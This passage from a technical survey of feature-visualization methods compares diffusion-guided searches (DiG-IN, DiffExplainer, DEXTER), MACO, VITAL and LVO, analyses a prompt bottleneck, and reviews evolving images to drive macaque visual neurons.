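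The pictures are good at showing how similar neurons differ. Four neurons all responded to water, but each responded most to a particular kind, and none responded strongly to the pictures made for the other three. A second group of four responded to reddish sand, and a third to leaves. Pictures made for one neuron gave it a mean activation of at least 12.8, while no other neuron in its group averaged more than 3.8 on them. One leaf neuron responded most to yellow leaves on the ground, and another to green leaves in bushes. People would probably have trouble finding these differences by looking at photographs, which usually vary in many ways at once.

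Augustin and colleagues caution that they show one concept per neuron and do not try to list every concept it responds to. This limit follows from how the search starts, which is with only the best object name. For the CaffeNet unit that responds to both human faces and lion faces, DiG-IN would probably start from one of the two and show only that kind of face. Running the search from several object names would be an obvious improvement, but it would take several times as much computation.

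The search also has trouble recovering from a bad start. When Augustin and colleagues tried to change a photograph into one of a Clumber, a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion did not associate the word with dogs and generated a person. Optimisation restored the background but did not produce a dog.

DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph. It first finds a starting noise and a set of empty-prompt conditionings that reproduce the photograph, and a segmentation network marks the main object. It then searches for one picture that raises the neuron's activation and one that lowers it, with a penalty on changes to the object. The two pictures differ mainly in their backgrounds, which makes them useful for finding spurious features. Because they can be compared with the original photograph, it is also easier to see what changed the activation than with a picture made from scratch.

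### DiffExplainer's continuous prompt

DiG-IN's optimised inputs produce one picture, and getting another means running the search again from different noise. *DiffExplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for a prompt whose images activate the unit whatever the starting noise.

A text encoder represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector from a fixed table. DiffExplainer adds a vector that need not be in the table and adjusts it by gradient ascent. The simplest version of the prompt contains a start marker, one adjustable vector and an end marker. A researcher can also add fixed words, such as "the shape of", to find out which shapes activate the unit. Write $v$ for the adjustable vector and $G(x_T, v)$ for the picture that the whole sampler produces from it. For a hidden unit, the objective is

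$$v^* = \arg\max_v \; \mathbb{E}_{x_T}\big[\,s(G(x_T, v))\,\big].$$

DiffExplainer draws new starting noise at every optimisation step. If the noise were fixed, the vector would overfit to it and stop producing varied pictures. Li and colleagues averaged over noise for the same reason when they searched for BigGAN class embeddings. After the search, an ordinary sampling run with new noise produces another picture. The differences between these pictures suggest which details don't affect the unit's response.

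DiffExplainer makes backpropagation practical by using a latent consistency model, a version of a diffusion model that needs fewer than ten sampling steps.

The main drawback is that the optimised vector need not correspond to any word, so one has to look at the pictures it produces to find out what the prompt means.

### DEXTER's search for real words

A search over real words has no gradient to follow, because there is no small step from, say, "lake" to "harbour". *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training something that influences the choice of words.

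DEXTER starts with the template "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, gives each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary a score for each blank. On its own, BERT would score the words most likely to occur in such a sentence highest. To change these scores, DEXTER places a single vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence. It trains only this vector and keeps BERT, the diffusion model and the network under study frozen.

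A method called Gumbel-softmax makes the choice trainable. Suppose the scores for three candidate words are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. To sample a word with exactly these probabilities, the method adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the word with the highest total. The diffusion model receives only that word. For the backward pass, the method replaces the selection with a softmax of the same noisy scores, which has a gradient. This gradient is only approximate, but it lets training make a word more likely if moving towards it would raise the activation.

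BERT and Stable Diffusion's text encoder use different vocabularies, so a fixed table translates between them. A BERT word with no counterpart becomes a vector of zeros, which gives the diffusion model no information, and training discourages the use of such words.

The diffusion model then draws a picture, and DEXTER computes a loss from the unit's output $n$:

$$\ell(n) = \begin{cases} -n & \text{for a feature neuron,}\\ -\log n & \text{for a class neuron.}\end{cases}$$

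For a feature neuron, which is in an intermediate layer, $n$ is the activation, and for a class neuron it is the probability the classifier gives the class. As in Plug and Play, the gradient from the class loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1. If there are several target units, DEXTER adds their losses.

These losses alone did not work well. The gradient has to pass through the network under study, the diffusion model, the text encoder and BERT, and Carnemolla and colleagues found that it was too small by the time it reached the trainable vector. They added a second loss with a shorter path. For each blank, DEXTER records the average loss that followed each word it has tried and stores a word with a low average as the target $y_i$. It then trains BERT's output towards that word:

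$$L = \sum_k \ell(n_k) \;-\; \sum_i \log p_i(y_i),$$

where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability BERT gives to the stored word for blank $i$. Using averages stops one lucky picture from making a bad word the target.

The second loss works much like trial and error, making a word that led to high activations more likely to be chosen again, even if no useful gradient came through the diffusion model. Carnemolla and colleagues tested its effect on a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. They used 15 classes whose five most important features human annotators had all judged spurious, and 15 whose top five were all "core" features, meaning part of the object. For each prompt they generated 100 pictures and counted how many activated the intended class.

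| Prompt | Spurious-feature classes | Core-feature classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| DEXTER, one word | 34.0 | 53.9 | 43.9 |
| DEXTER, several words, without the second loss | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER, several words | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

The multi-word search almost completely fails without the second loss. Carnemolla and colleagues did not test this loss with the gradient through the diffusion model switched off, so it is unclear how much that computationally intensive gradient contributes.

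When a classifier relies on the object itself, DEXTER does hardly better than using the class name as the prompt. Most of its advantage comes from classes where the classifier relies on something else, which the class name would not mention. One would hope for this pattern, but the results vary so much between classes that a gain measured on 15 of them is uncertain. DiffExplainer had a mean of 39.8 in the same experiment, but the experiment replaced its continuous prompts with captions, so the score is weak evidence of how well those prompts work.

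To explain a class in writing, DEXTER generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to that class. A vision-language model, ChatGPT-4o mini, writes a one-sentence caption for each picture. A second instance of the same model receives the captions, identifies the attributes they share, and writes a report that ends by stating whether the class is biased.

The second model never receives the pictures, so the report can miss visual details that the captions leave out. The instructions tell the captioner to describe a person's age and ethnic features, so reports on pictures of people will probably include these whether or not they matter to the classifier.

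Unlike DiG-IN, DEXTER needs no training photographs. Its search takes about ten minutes per class on three H100 processors, and generating 100 pictures and the report takes about 15 seconds more.

### The prompt bottleneck

A unit may respond to something that no prompt describes well. Zhou and colleagues call this an information bottleneck and argue that it affects hidden units more than class outputs, because a class usually has a name that works as a prompt.

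A small example shows the drawback of this. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of photograph: still water, foaming water, sand and grass. The unit's activation is 1 for foaming water and 0 for everything else. The only prompts are "water", which produces still and foaming water equally often, "land", which produces sand and grass equally often, and the empty prompt. The target mean activation is 0.5.

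The ideal tilted distribution raises foaming water to 50% and gives each of the other kinds 16.7%, so its KL divergence from natural images is 0.14. Only the prompt "water" reaches the target, with a divergence of 0.69. Its pictures would also suggest that the unit responds to water in general. No prompt reaches a target above 0.5.

In general, let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of image distributions that some prompt can produce, and let $p$, $q_\beta$ and $m$ be the natural images, the ideal tilted distribution and the target activation, as before. Then

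$$\min_{\substack{q\in\mathcal{Q}\\ \mathbb{E}_q[s]\ge m}} \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p)\;\;\ge\;\inf_{\substack{q\in\mathcal{Q}\\ \mathbb{E}_q[s]\ge m}} \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta).$$

The left side of the inequality is how much further the best suitable prompt moves from natural images than the ideal distribution does. This extra distance is at least as large as the right side, which is the divergence between the ideal distribution and the closest suitable prompt. In the example, both sides are 0.55.

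The inequality follows from the earlier proof that tilting is optimal, which also shows that, for any $q$ that meets the target,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p).$$

This derivation uses no property of prompts, so the same inequality holds for the distributions that a GAN's codes can produce, or for any other restricted set. If some prompt produces $q_\beta$ exactly, the right side is zero and there is no bottleneck. The derivation therefore shows what effect a bottleneck would have, but only experiments can show how severe it is for real units.

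#### Continuous prompts

The inequality applies to continuous prompts, because Zhou and colleagues define $\mathcal{Q}$ in terms of prompt vectors. Their explanation for the bottleneck is that many hidden features are too fine-grained, mixed or non-verbal for language. This explanation fits continuous prompts less well, because a vector that matches no word can produce a pattern that has no name.

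A user study by Carnemolla and colleagues gives some support to this distinction. A hundred people compared pictures from DiffExplainer and DEXTER with heat maps of the image regions that mattered to the classifier. They favoured DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour, and DEXTER for meaning and context, as one would expect if continuous vectors can capture visual patterns that words miss. But DiffExplainer's pictures were also less realistic and often looked like abstract patterns, so people may have been judging the pictures' style as well as how well they matched the classifier.

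In the DINOv3 tests, DiffExplainer's continuous prompts activated the features almost as strongly as EnergyDPS did, but its pictures scored worse on QualiCLIP, a measure of image quality. The inequality predicts this kind of loss in quality, but so does the simpler explanation that suitable prompts existed and the optimiser failed to find them. Running many longer searches on the same features could distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the quality gap closes.

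Even a severe bottleneck would not prove that guidance does better. The inequality compares prompts with the ideal distribution, which EnergyDPS only approximates.

#### DiG-IN

The argument does not carry over directly to DiG-IN. Each run produces a single picture, and a distribution concentrated on one picture has infinite KL divergence from the distribution of natural images, so the inequality holds but is useless. One could collect pictures from many runs, but each run has its own noise and conditionings, and there may be no single prompt that would produce the same collection.

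DiG-IN also allows far more freedom than a prompt does. Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, so with 25 separate copies DiG-IN can adjust about 1.5 million numbers, not counting the empty-prompt conditionings. The picture has only 786,432 colour values, so the number of adjustable values does not limit the search.

Changing the starting noise could in principle remove the bottleneck altogether. With small enough steps, a deterministic sampler is reversible, so almost any latent has some starting noise that leads to it. But if the search could choose any noise, the prior would no longer keep the pictures natural, because sufficiently unlikely noise can lead to unnatural ones.

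DiG-IN hardly moves the noise. In the experiment with 15 rounds, the step size was 0.025 for the conditionings and 0.00025 for the noise. The optimiser changes each number by at most roughly its step size per round, so an entry of the noise moves by at most about 0.004 in total, compared with a standard deviation of 1. Many small coordinated changes can still affect a picture, but the conditionings probably account for most of the change. They can vary from one denoising step to the next in ways that no written prompt can, so a bottleneck is much less of a concern for DiG-IN than for DEXTER. DiG-IN's more serious weakness is that it maximises activation without controlling how typical the pictures are.

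### What words are good for

Prompts made of real words may be worth some loss of precision because people can read them without having to work out what several pictures have in common. Words are also easier than pictures to compare across units, classifiers and repeated searches. For a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, DEXTER found "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for one class and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the other, which suggests that the classifier relies on the background.

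Words are also easy to test: one can add a word to a prompt, generate new pictures, and measure whether the activation rises. Carnemolla and colleagues added the most prominent visual cue from each of their written reports to the image prompt, and the classifier's activation increased. This is good evidence that the language model did not simply invent the cues, although they tested the cues only on pictures from the same kind of generator. Searching for real photographs that match the words would be a more independent test.

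A short list of words can still leave out something important. For a classifier that detects blonde hair, DEXTER's four words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". These suggest a possible gender bias but don't show that the class is about hair.

DEXTER's approach seems a sensible first choice for class outputs, because a few words can often describe what matters. For hidden units, it would make more sense to search with a continuous prompt or with guidance, and look for words afterwards. One could caption the resulting pictures, use the caption as a prompt, and measure how much of the activation remains. If most of the activation is lost, and rewriting the caption does not restore it, that would be direct evidence of a bottleneck for that unit.

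## Weaker constraints than a full generator

A trained generator supplies whole objects and backgrounds, including parts that may have no effect on the unit. Three methods keep images readable while adding less outside material. MACO fixes how much of each spatial frequency an image contains. VITAL compares the activations that an image and real photographs produce in the network under study. Latent visualization by optimization (LVO) starts with an image from a diffusion model and continues by gradient ascent.

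### MACO: natural frequencies, free phases

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which determines where its bright bands fall. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ converts pixels into magnitudes $r$ and phases $\varphi$, and its inverse converts them back.

In 2017 Olah and colleagues published what became the standard method for searching over these waves instead of pixels. It strengthens the low frequencies and applies about a dozen kinds of random transformation to the image during the search. It gives clear pictures for older networks such as VGG but not for deeper ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) suggests that high frequencies cause the failure. The researchers used the Fourier method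 to make ten pictures for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a set of patches. On average, these pictures had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do, a problem the researchers did not see with VGG.

Their own method, MACO, takes the magnitudes out of the search:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big].$$

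Here $\tau$ is a random crop, covering about a quarter of the image on average, with a little added noise. The search takes 256 steps. The magnitudes $r$, averaged over ImageNet, are the only information MACO uses from photographs.

Changing only the phases can change an image greatly. For example, if a wave of height 1 and a wave of height ⅓ with a third of the wavelength both rise through zero at the same point, their sum is a plateau with steep sides, like a bright bar with sharp edges. Shifting the shorter wave by half its own wavelength turns the plateau into a single peak, twice as high at the centre. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

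An image with natural magnitudes can still look unnatural. With random phases it resembles blurred clouds, so the search has to coordinate the phases of thousands of waves to produce an object. MACO also cannot produce some very simple images, such as plain grey or a single set of stripes, because every frequency must appear at its average strength. For a unit that responds to fine stripes, the search can concentrate the average amount of fine detail in one part of the image, but it cannot add more.

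Fel and colleagues tested MACO on three networks by generating pictures for 500 ImageNet class outputs. In the table, distance is how far a picture lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers. The last column gives the share of pictures assigned to the intended class, averaged over six other classifiers.

| Network | Distance: MACO / Fourier | FID: MACO / Fourier | Recognised by other classifiers: MACO / Fourier |
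|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

Other classifiers recognise MACO's pictures far more often, but FID improves only slightly.

A further experiment on FlexiViT suggests that the magnitude constraint does little by itself. Without crops or noise, MACO's FID was 325, slightly worse than the 313 of the Fourier method without its transformations. Adding crops and noise lowered MACO's FID to 208, while the Fourier method's own transformations lowered its FID only to 259. The constraint may work well only with crops, or MACO may use better transformations. The crops and noise made MACO's images more realistic but also cut the average class output from 11.7 to 5.1.

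MACO pictures often contain filler and repeated patterns. To show which parts matter, the method averages the pixel gradients over the whole search and makes areas with small gradients transparent. This doesn't change the search, and it adds almost no computation because backpropagation to the phases passes through the pixels anyway.

Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of their comparison because, they argued, a learned prior would inevitably score better on realism. They also conceded that a picture may need an unnatural spectrum to show what a network relies on, including spurious features. One example would be a classifier that relies on a faint high-frequency pattern.

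### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

Pixel and Fourier searches tend to repeat a fragment because each copy adds to the activation. To avoid this, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in intermediate layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs. Zhou and colleagues class VITAL as activation maximisation, but its loss does not reward higher activation.

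For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues cut the training photographs into patches and take the 50 that activate the unit most, using at most one patch per photograph.

A channel produces one activation for each position in the image. VITAL sorts these from lowest to highest, does the same for every reference, and compares values of equal rank. Write $a^{\ell,c}_{(k)}(x)$ for the $k$-th lowest activation of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$. With $N$ references $x'_j$, the loss is

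$$L(x) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{w_\ell}{C_\ell D_\ell} \sum_{c,k}\Big(a^{\ell,c}_{(k)}(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a^{\ell,c}_{(k)}(x'_j)\Big)^2,$$

where $C_\ell$ is the number of channels, $D_\ell$ the number of positions, and $w_\ell$ the weight given to the layer. The full loss can also include small penalties on total variation and extreme pixel values.

Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1, 4 and 2 at four positions in the generated image. Two reference images give 0, 6, 1, 1 and 2, 0, 8, 2. Sorting each reference's activations and averaging them by rank gives 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 7. The loss therefore pushes the 5 up to 7, the 4 down to 1.5, the 2 down to 1.5 and the 1 down to 0. The generated image had two fairly strong responses where the references have one, and the loss suppresses the weaker of them. The loss doesn't constrain where in the image the strong response occurs.

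For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by a relevance score before sorting. Photographs that activate an ear detector often contain grass, and matching every activation without this score would copy the grass too. The score is computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the unit and passes its activation backwards, dividing it among earlier activations according to how much each contributed. Activations that grass causes in early channels get a score near zero if they contribute nothing to the ear detector.

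The tests of VITAL used five ImageNet classifiers, with three pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. The own-accuracy column shows how often the network under study assigned a picture to the intended class. The CLIP column shows how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, did so. FID uses features from ResNet50.

| Network | Own accuracy: VITAL / MACO | CLIP accuracy: VITAL / MACO / photographs | FID: VITAL / MACO |
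|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 99.9% / 29.4% | 66.6% / 12.9% / 69.1% | 59 / 361 |
| ConvNeXt | 100.0% / 66.1% | 63.5% / 7.2% / 65.7% | 89 / 370 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.9% / 9.2% | 58.7% / 9.3% / 70.6% | 79 / 419 |
| ViT-L-16 | 99.8% / 44.3% | 68.2% / 3.9% / 64.8% | 128 / 372 |
| ViT-L-32 | 89.6% / 24.9% | 56.0% / 17.5% / 65.8% | 174 / 281 |

CLIP's accuracy is the most informative of these measures because VITAL does not optimise anything inside CLIP. FID is less informative because it compares the features of generated and real images, which is close to VITAL's own objective. Even so, DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics, had a better FID than VITAL on ResNet50 (36) when it generated 64 images at once, although CLIP classified only 30% of its images correctly.

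MACO does surprisingly badly in this test. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers correctly classified most of its pictures, but here ResNet50 misclassified most of the pictures made to activate its own class outputs. The two groups used different networks and optimisers. The result also depends on image size. MACO's accuracy on ResNet50 fell from 29% to 2% when Görgün and colleagues made its pictures larger, possibly because MACO optimises crops while the accuracy test uses the whole image. VITAL's lead is probably real, given CLIP's results, but much of it may be due to MACO's settings.

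For 90 hidden units in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared generated pictures with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. A randomly chosen generated picture activated the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from this set 56% of the time for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. VITAL's pictures therefore activate hidden units about as strongly as these photographs do, although the method does not directly optimize for high activation.

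VITAL does poorly on scenes with a complex layout, such as those with ambulances and vacuum cleaners. It also distorts details, most visibly in a Persian cat, and its pictures of scorpions and water snakes for ViT-L-32 do not clearly show the animals. Görgün and colleagues attribute the lost detail to distribution matching, which is consistent with sorting discarding positions.

### VITAL's references are a prior

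VITAL does not use a trained generator, but its 50 reference photographs are still a prior drawn from data. For class outputs, the photographs influence the image more than the output itself does, because the class loss covers only the layers before the output. If someone retrained only the last layer of a classifier so that its "tiger" output responded to water, VITAL would still produce the same picture of a tiger from the same tiger photographs.

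Adding relevance scores makes the method take the output into account again. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture then showed mainly the cap and the spore colour rather than the whole mushroom. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how well people understand the picture and how faithful it is to the network. The class results in the table come from the version without relevance scores, which favours understanding.

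In the supplement to *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues tested how much the references matter by mixing photographs of other classes into the reference set for ResNet50 and generating the pictures again.

| Photographs from other classes | ResNet50 accuracy | CLIP accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% | 73 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% | 87 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% | 113 |

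The VITAL paper takes the gradual decline in the pictures as a sign of stability. But the network's own accuracy did not fall at all, even as CLIP recognised the pictures less and less well. The unwanted photographs changed the pictures in ways that barely affected the class output. High accuracy on the network under study is therefore weak evidence that everything in a VITAL picture matters to the unit.

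The references don't have to come from the training set. With test photographs as references, CLIP still recognised 61.6% of the pictures. When a unit responds to several things, Görgün and colleagues divide its top patches into clusters and use each cluster as the references for a separate picture. For channel 485 of ResNet50, this gave separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, which MACO had mixed together. An activation-maximising search could find a third thing that no photograph in the collection shows, but VITAL does not search for one.

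### LVO: units inside a diffusion model

Diffusion models also have units, and dataset examples can show what activates them. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses this approach on FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model that generates images in four steps. It runs 100,000 prompts through the model. For 256 of the 49,152 features in each transcoder, it finds the five prompts that activate the feature most and maps where in the image the activation occurs. Steering instead amplifies a feature while the model generates an image. This shows what the feature does to the output, which may differ from what activates it.

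In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) introduced LVO, a four-stage method that searches for the cause directly. They used an existing sparse autoencoder to study one attention layer in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in various artistic styles.

1. **Choose the time-steps.** The same unit can respond to different things early and late in denoising, but 1,000 pictures per unit would be too many to study. Szokalski and Modrzejewski run the model on its training data and count how often each unit is among the 20 most active at each time-step. They keep up to three peaks in this count, at least 100 steps apart, and make a separate picture for each.
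2. **Make a starting image.** They generate a picture while amplifying the unit at the time-steps where it is normally active. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, this means adding $\lambda d_i$ to the layer's activations, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\lambda$ is 500 times its highest recorded activation. For a raw channel the factor is 50.
3. **Search the latent.** From the starting image's latent $z$, they take 100 gradient steps towards higher activation. Searching pixels instead would mean backpropagating through the autoencoder that compresses images, which took about ten times as long and tends to add checkerboard patterns.
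4. **Decode the latent** into an image.

At a time-step such as 300, the denoising network normally receives a partly noisy latent. A clean latent resembles the input it receives at a much later stage of denoising. LVO can therefore mix fresh noise into the latent before every pass, in the same proportions as in training at that time-step. This made some pictures clearer and others worse, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski try each unit with and without the added noise and keep the better-looking result.

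Two penalties keep the latent within the range that the decoder handles well:

$$R_{\text{range}} = \operatorname{mean}\big(\max(0, |z|-3)^2\big), \qquad R_{\text{moment}} = |\operatorname{mean}(z)| + |\operatorname{sd}(z) - 1| .$$

Entries between −3 and 3 add nothing to the range penalty, while an entry of 5 contributes 4 before averaging. The moment penalty keeps the average of all entries near 0 and their standard deviation near 1, which preserves at least the overall spread of a typical sample. A conventional penalty on size would pull every entry towards 0. The all-zero vector is the most probable value but is nothing like a typical sample, as in the earlier 10,000-coordinate example. Szokalski and Modrzejewski use the moment penalty only for sparse-autoencoder features, because it gave inconsistent results for raw channels. Raw channels benefited from a total-variation penalty and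 slightly blurred gradients. For both features and channels, the method also uses small random shifts, rotations and rescalings, and damps the high frequencies in the gradient.

#### What the pictures showed

Without the starting image, the search ended in noise for all six raw channels and all six features tested. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran this comparison before they tuned most of the other constraints, so it doesn't show whether those constraints could have replaced the starting image. Running the search for 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the usual step size also brought back high-frequency artefacts. The diffusion model does not confine the search as a full generator would, so LVO depends on starting near a readable picture and stopping early.

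Sparse-autoencoder features gave clearer pictures than raw channels, as four examples show.

| Unit | Pictures at the chosen time-steps | Highest activation in the search | Activation in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Mixed fur, eyes, noses and feathers | 14.3 | 3–5 |
| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one step, noise at two | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Feature 9984 | Diagonal strokes at every step | 10.6 | at most 3–4 |
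| Feature 10331 | A human figure at two of three steps | 6.7 | not given |

The searches raised the activation of the raw channels, so weak optimisation doesn't explain their unclear pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the difference to the channels' mixed meanings. That seems likely, but the two groups also had different starting strengths and penalties. In early convolutional layers, raw channels gave clear geometric and colour patterns even with a naive version of the method, perhaps because the gradient passes through fewer blocks.

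Feature 9984 is the best example of LVO's usefulness. The real images that activated it most shared no object or texture, and it was hard to tell from them what the feature responded to. LVO produced coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, at every chosen time-step and from different random seeds. After seeing these strokes, one can see the same diagonal composition in the real images. Steering the feature gave grey-beige pictures without a consistent diagonal, so the strokes probably came from the search rather than from the starting image.

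The starting image can have more influence in other cases. At its third time-step, feature 10331 reached an activation of only 1.8, and the result looked much like the plain picture the search started from. For feature 27, strong steering alone produced flowers, so the flowers in the optimised picture are weaker evidence of what activates the feature.

The pictures also depend on the settings. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski strengthened the random transformations, the picture for feature 14 changed from what looked like a muddy crowd to what looked like cables, as in the feature's dataset examples. The researchers suggest that the stronger constraint helped the search escape a poor local maximum. But they judged settings by eye, and if pictures that matched the dataset examples looked better to them, those pictures are not an independent check on the examples.

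The evaluation was entirely qualitative and covered one layer of one model, with settings tuned on the first 30 channels and the first 30 features. It shows that LVO can reveal something that dataset examples leave unclear, but not how often it does.

### What each method can draw

The methods take different things from outside the unit, and this determines what their pictures can contain.

| Method | Outside material | What the search can draw | What it excludes or rarely finds |
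|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | One average magnitude per frequency | Objects and textures that no photograph contains | Plain surfaces, a single set of stripes, unusual amounts of fine detail |
| VITAL | Activations of about 50 photographs | New arrangements of what the references contain | Triggers missing from the references |
| LVO | A starting image from the model under study | Patterns the search can reach from the start | Patterns far from the start |
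| Full generator | Everything the generator learned | Coherent scenes, including new combinations | Static and subjects the generator did not learn |

A full generator's main advantage is that it supplies an image's layout. MACO's magnitudes contain no information about where anything is, and VITAL discards positions within each layer, although its deeper layers still encode some shape. A whole bell pepper produced by MACO is therefore better evidence of what the classifier learned than one produced by a GAN, because the arrangement must have come from the classifier. If MACO produces scattered pieces, the reader faces the same uncertainty as with a pixel search.

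Plug and Play found that AlexNet's face detector responds to house windows. VITAL could show this unexpected trigger only if a suitable house were among the references. MACO could in principle draw a house, but a reader might not recognise it. If a unit responds to static, a full generator would hide this, and VITAL would show whatever the top photographs contain instead. MACO might show some of the static, but the amount of high-frequency detail in its images is fixed.

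Speed is not a strong reason to avoid a generator. Görgün and colleagues report that MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds per picture, while VITAL takes about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a hidden unit. LVO's search takes about a minute, after a much longer scan of the dataset to find the time-steps. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds on different hardware. Görgün and colleagues see diffusion models as a promising way to make VITAL's pictures photorealistic, but warn that the generator's artefacts could make the pictures less faithful.

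## Biological neurons and brain regions

Researchers can't backpropagate through a living neuron. They can only show an image and count the spikes, the brief electrical pulses that the neuron sends in response. One option is to use a search algorithm that needs only scores, showing the subject each synthetic image and using the neuron's firing as the score. Another is to record responses to ordinary photographs, train a network to predict them, and follow that network's gradient to generate an image. The neuron's response to that image is only a prediction until someone shows the image to the subject.

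### Evolving codes with a neuron as the judge

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, combined the DGN-AM generator with a genetic algorithm. They recorded from electrodes in the brains of macaque monkeys, mainly in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex shapes such as faces. Each experiment began with 40 codes that produced random grey textures, then repeated four operations:

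1. Turn the codes into images and show each one for a tenth of a second while the monkey looks at a fixed point.
2. Score each code by the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after its image appears, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds.
3. Keep the ten best codes unchanged.
4. Make 30 new codes. Each takes about three quarters of its numbers from one parent code and a quarter from another, and every number then has a 25% chance of a random change.

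Codes with higher scores are only mildly more likely to become parents. A code that scores two standard deviations above its generation's average is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average code. This limits the effect when a poor image gets a high score by chance, which can easily happen because each image appears only once per generation. The loop ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep its eyes still.

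The researchers ran 46 of these experiments on IT cortex in six monkeys, with some electrodes recording a single neuron and others a small group. The average response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 experiments, and the mean rise per animal was between 25 and 84 spikes per second. The researchers also showed reference images, such as faces, places and line drawings, among the synthetic ones throughout, and responses to these stayed level or fell slightly. The rise therefore came from the synthetic images, not from a general increase in neural activity.

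The comparison with photographs is less one-sided. The strongest response to a synthetic image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. The reference sets were small, with either 108 or 2,550 images, so a photograph that produces a stronger response may well exist.

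For one neuron, searches on different days all produced a brown object topped by a smaller, rounder pink or brown region with dark spots. Among 2,550 natural images, this neuron responded best to monkeys, and five of its top ten images showed a monkey's head and torso. At another site, the evolved images looked somewhat like a person in a mask and gown. The best photographs for that site showed an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys daily in this clothing, and they evoked about four more spikes per second than the evolved images. The search had started from grey textures, so the likeness did not come from those photographs, although an observer who knows about the worker will see it more easily.

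Ponce and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on human judgment of how the images looked. They used the fc6 layer of AlexNet, of which CaffeNet is a variant, to find photographs that were most, moderately, and least similar to an evolved image, then measured the same neurons' responses to ten of each. The neurons responded most strongly to the evolved images, next to the most similar photographs, and least to the rest. The evolved images therefore contained something that also activates the neurons when it appears in real photographs.

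The researchers also tested the primary visual cortex (V1) of a seventh monkey, where neurons' preferences were largely known. V1 neurons respond to edges at particular angles, which experimenters can measure with striped patterns. The angles in the part of the evolved image within each recording site's receptive field had an average correlation of 0.59 with the angles measured using stripes, compared with 0.01 when the pairings were shuffled.

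### Tests on artificial units

A recording session is too short to show whether the search missed a much better image. Artificial units can be tested as many times as needed, and for units in the first layer of CaffeNet the best image can be calculated. Each of these units' activations is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the best patch sets each value to its maximum where the weight is positive and its minimum where the weight is negative. Ponce and colleagues found that their evolved images resembled these calculated patches.

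Deeper layers have no such formula, so Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, compared the evolved images with the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet. They tested 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, and allowed 10,000 images per search, a realistic number for a session with an animal. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.7, the best in all of ImageNet gave 40.6, and the evolved image gave 72.4. In 26 of the 28 layers tested, the evolved images typically activated units more strongly than the best ImageNet photograph did. The exceptions were the early layers of two Inception networks.

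A search from random codes can find an image that activates a unit more than every photograph does, yet still miss stronger images that the generator could produce. When Xiao and Kreiman started the search from a unit's 20 best photographs instead, it ended at higher activations in the later layers. In the second convolutional layer, the starting point made no significant difference.

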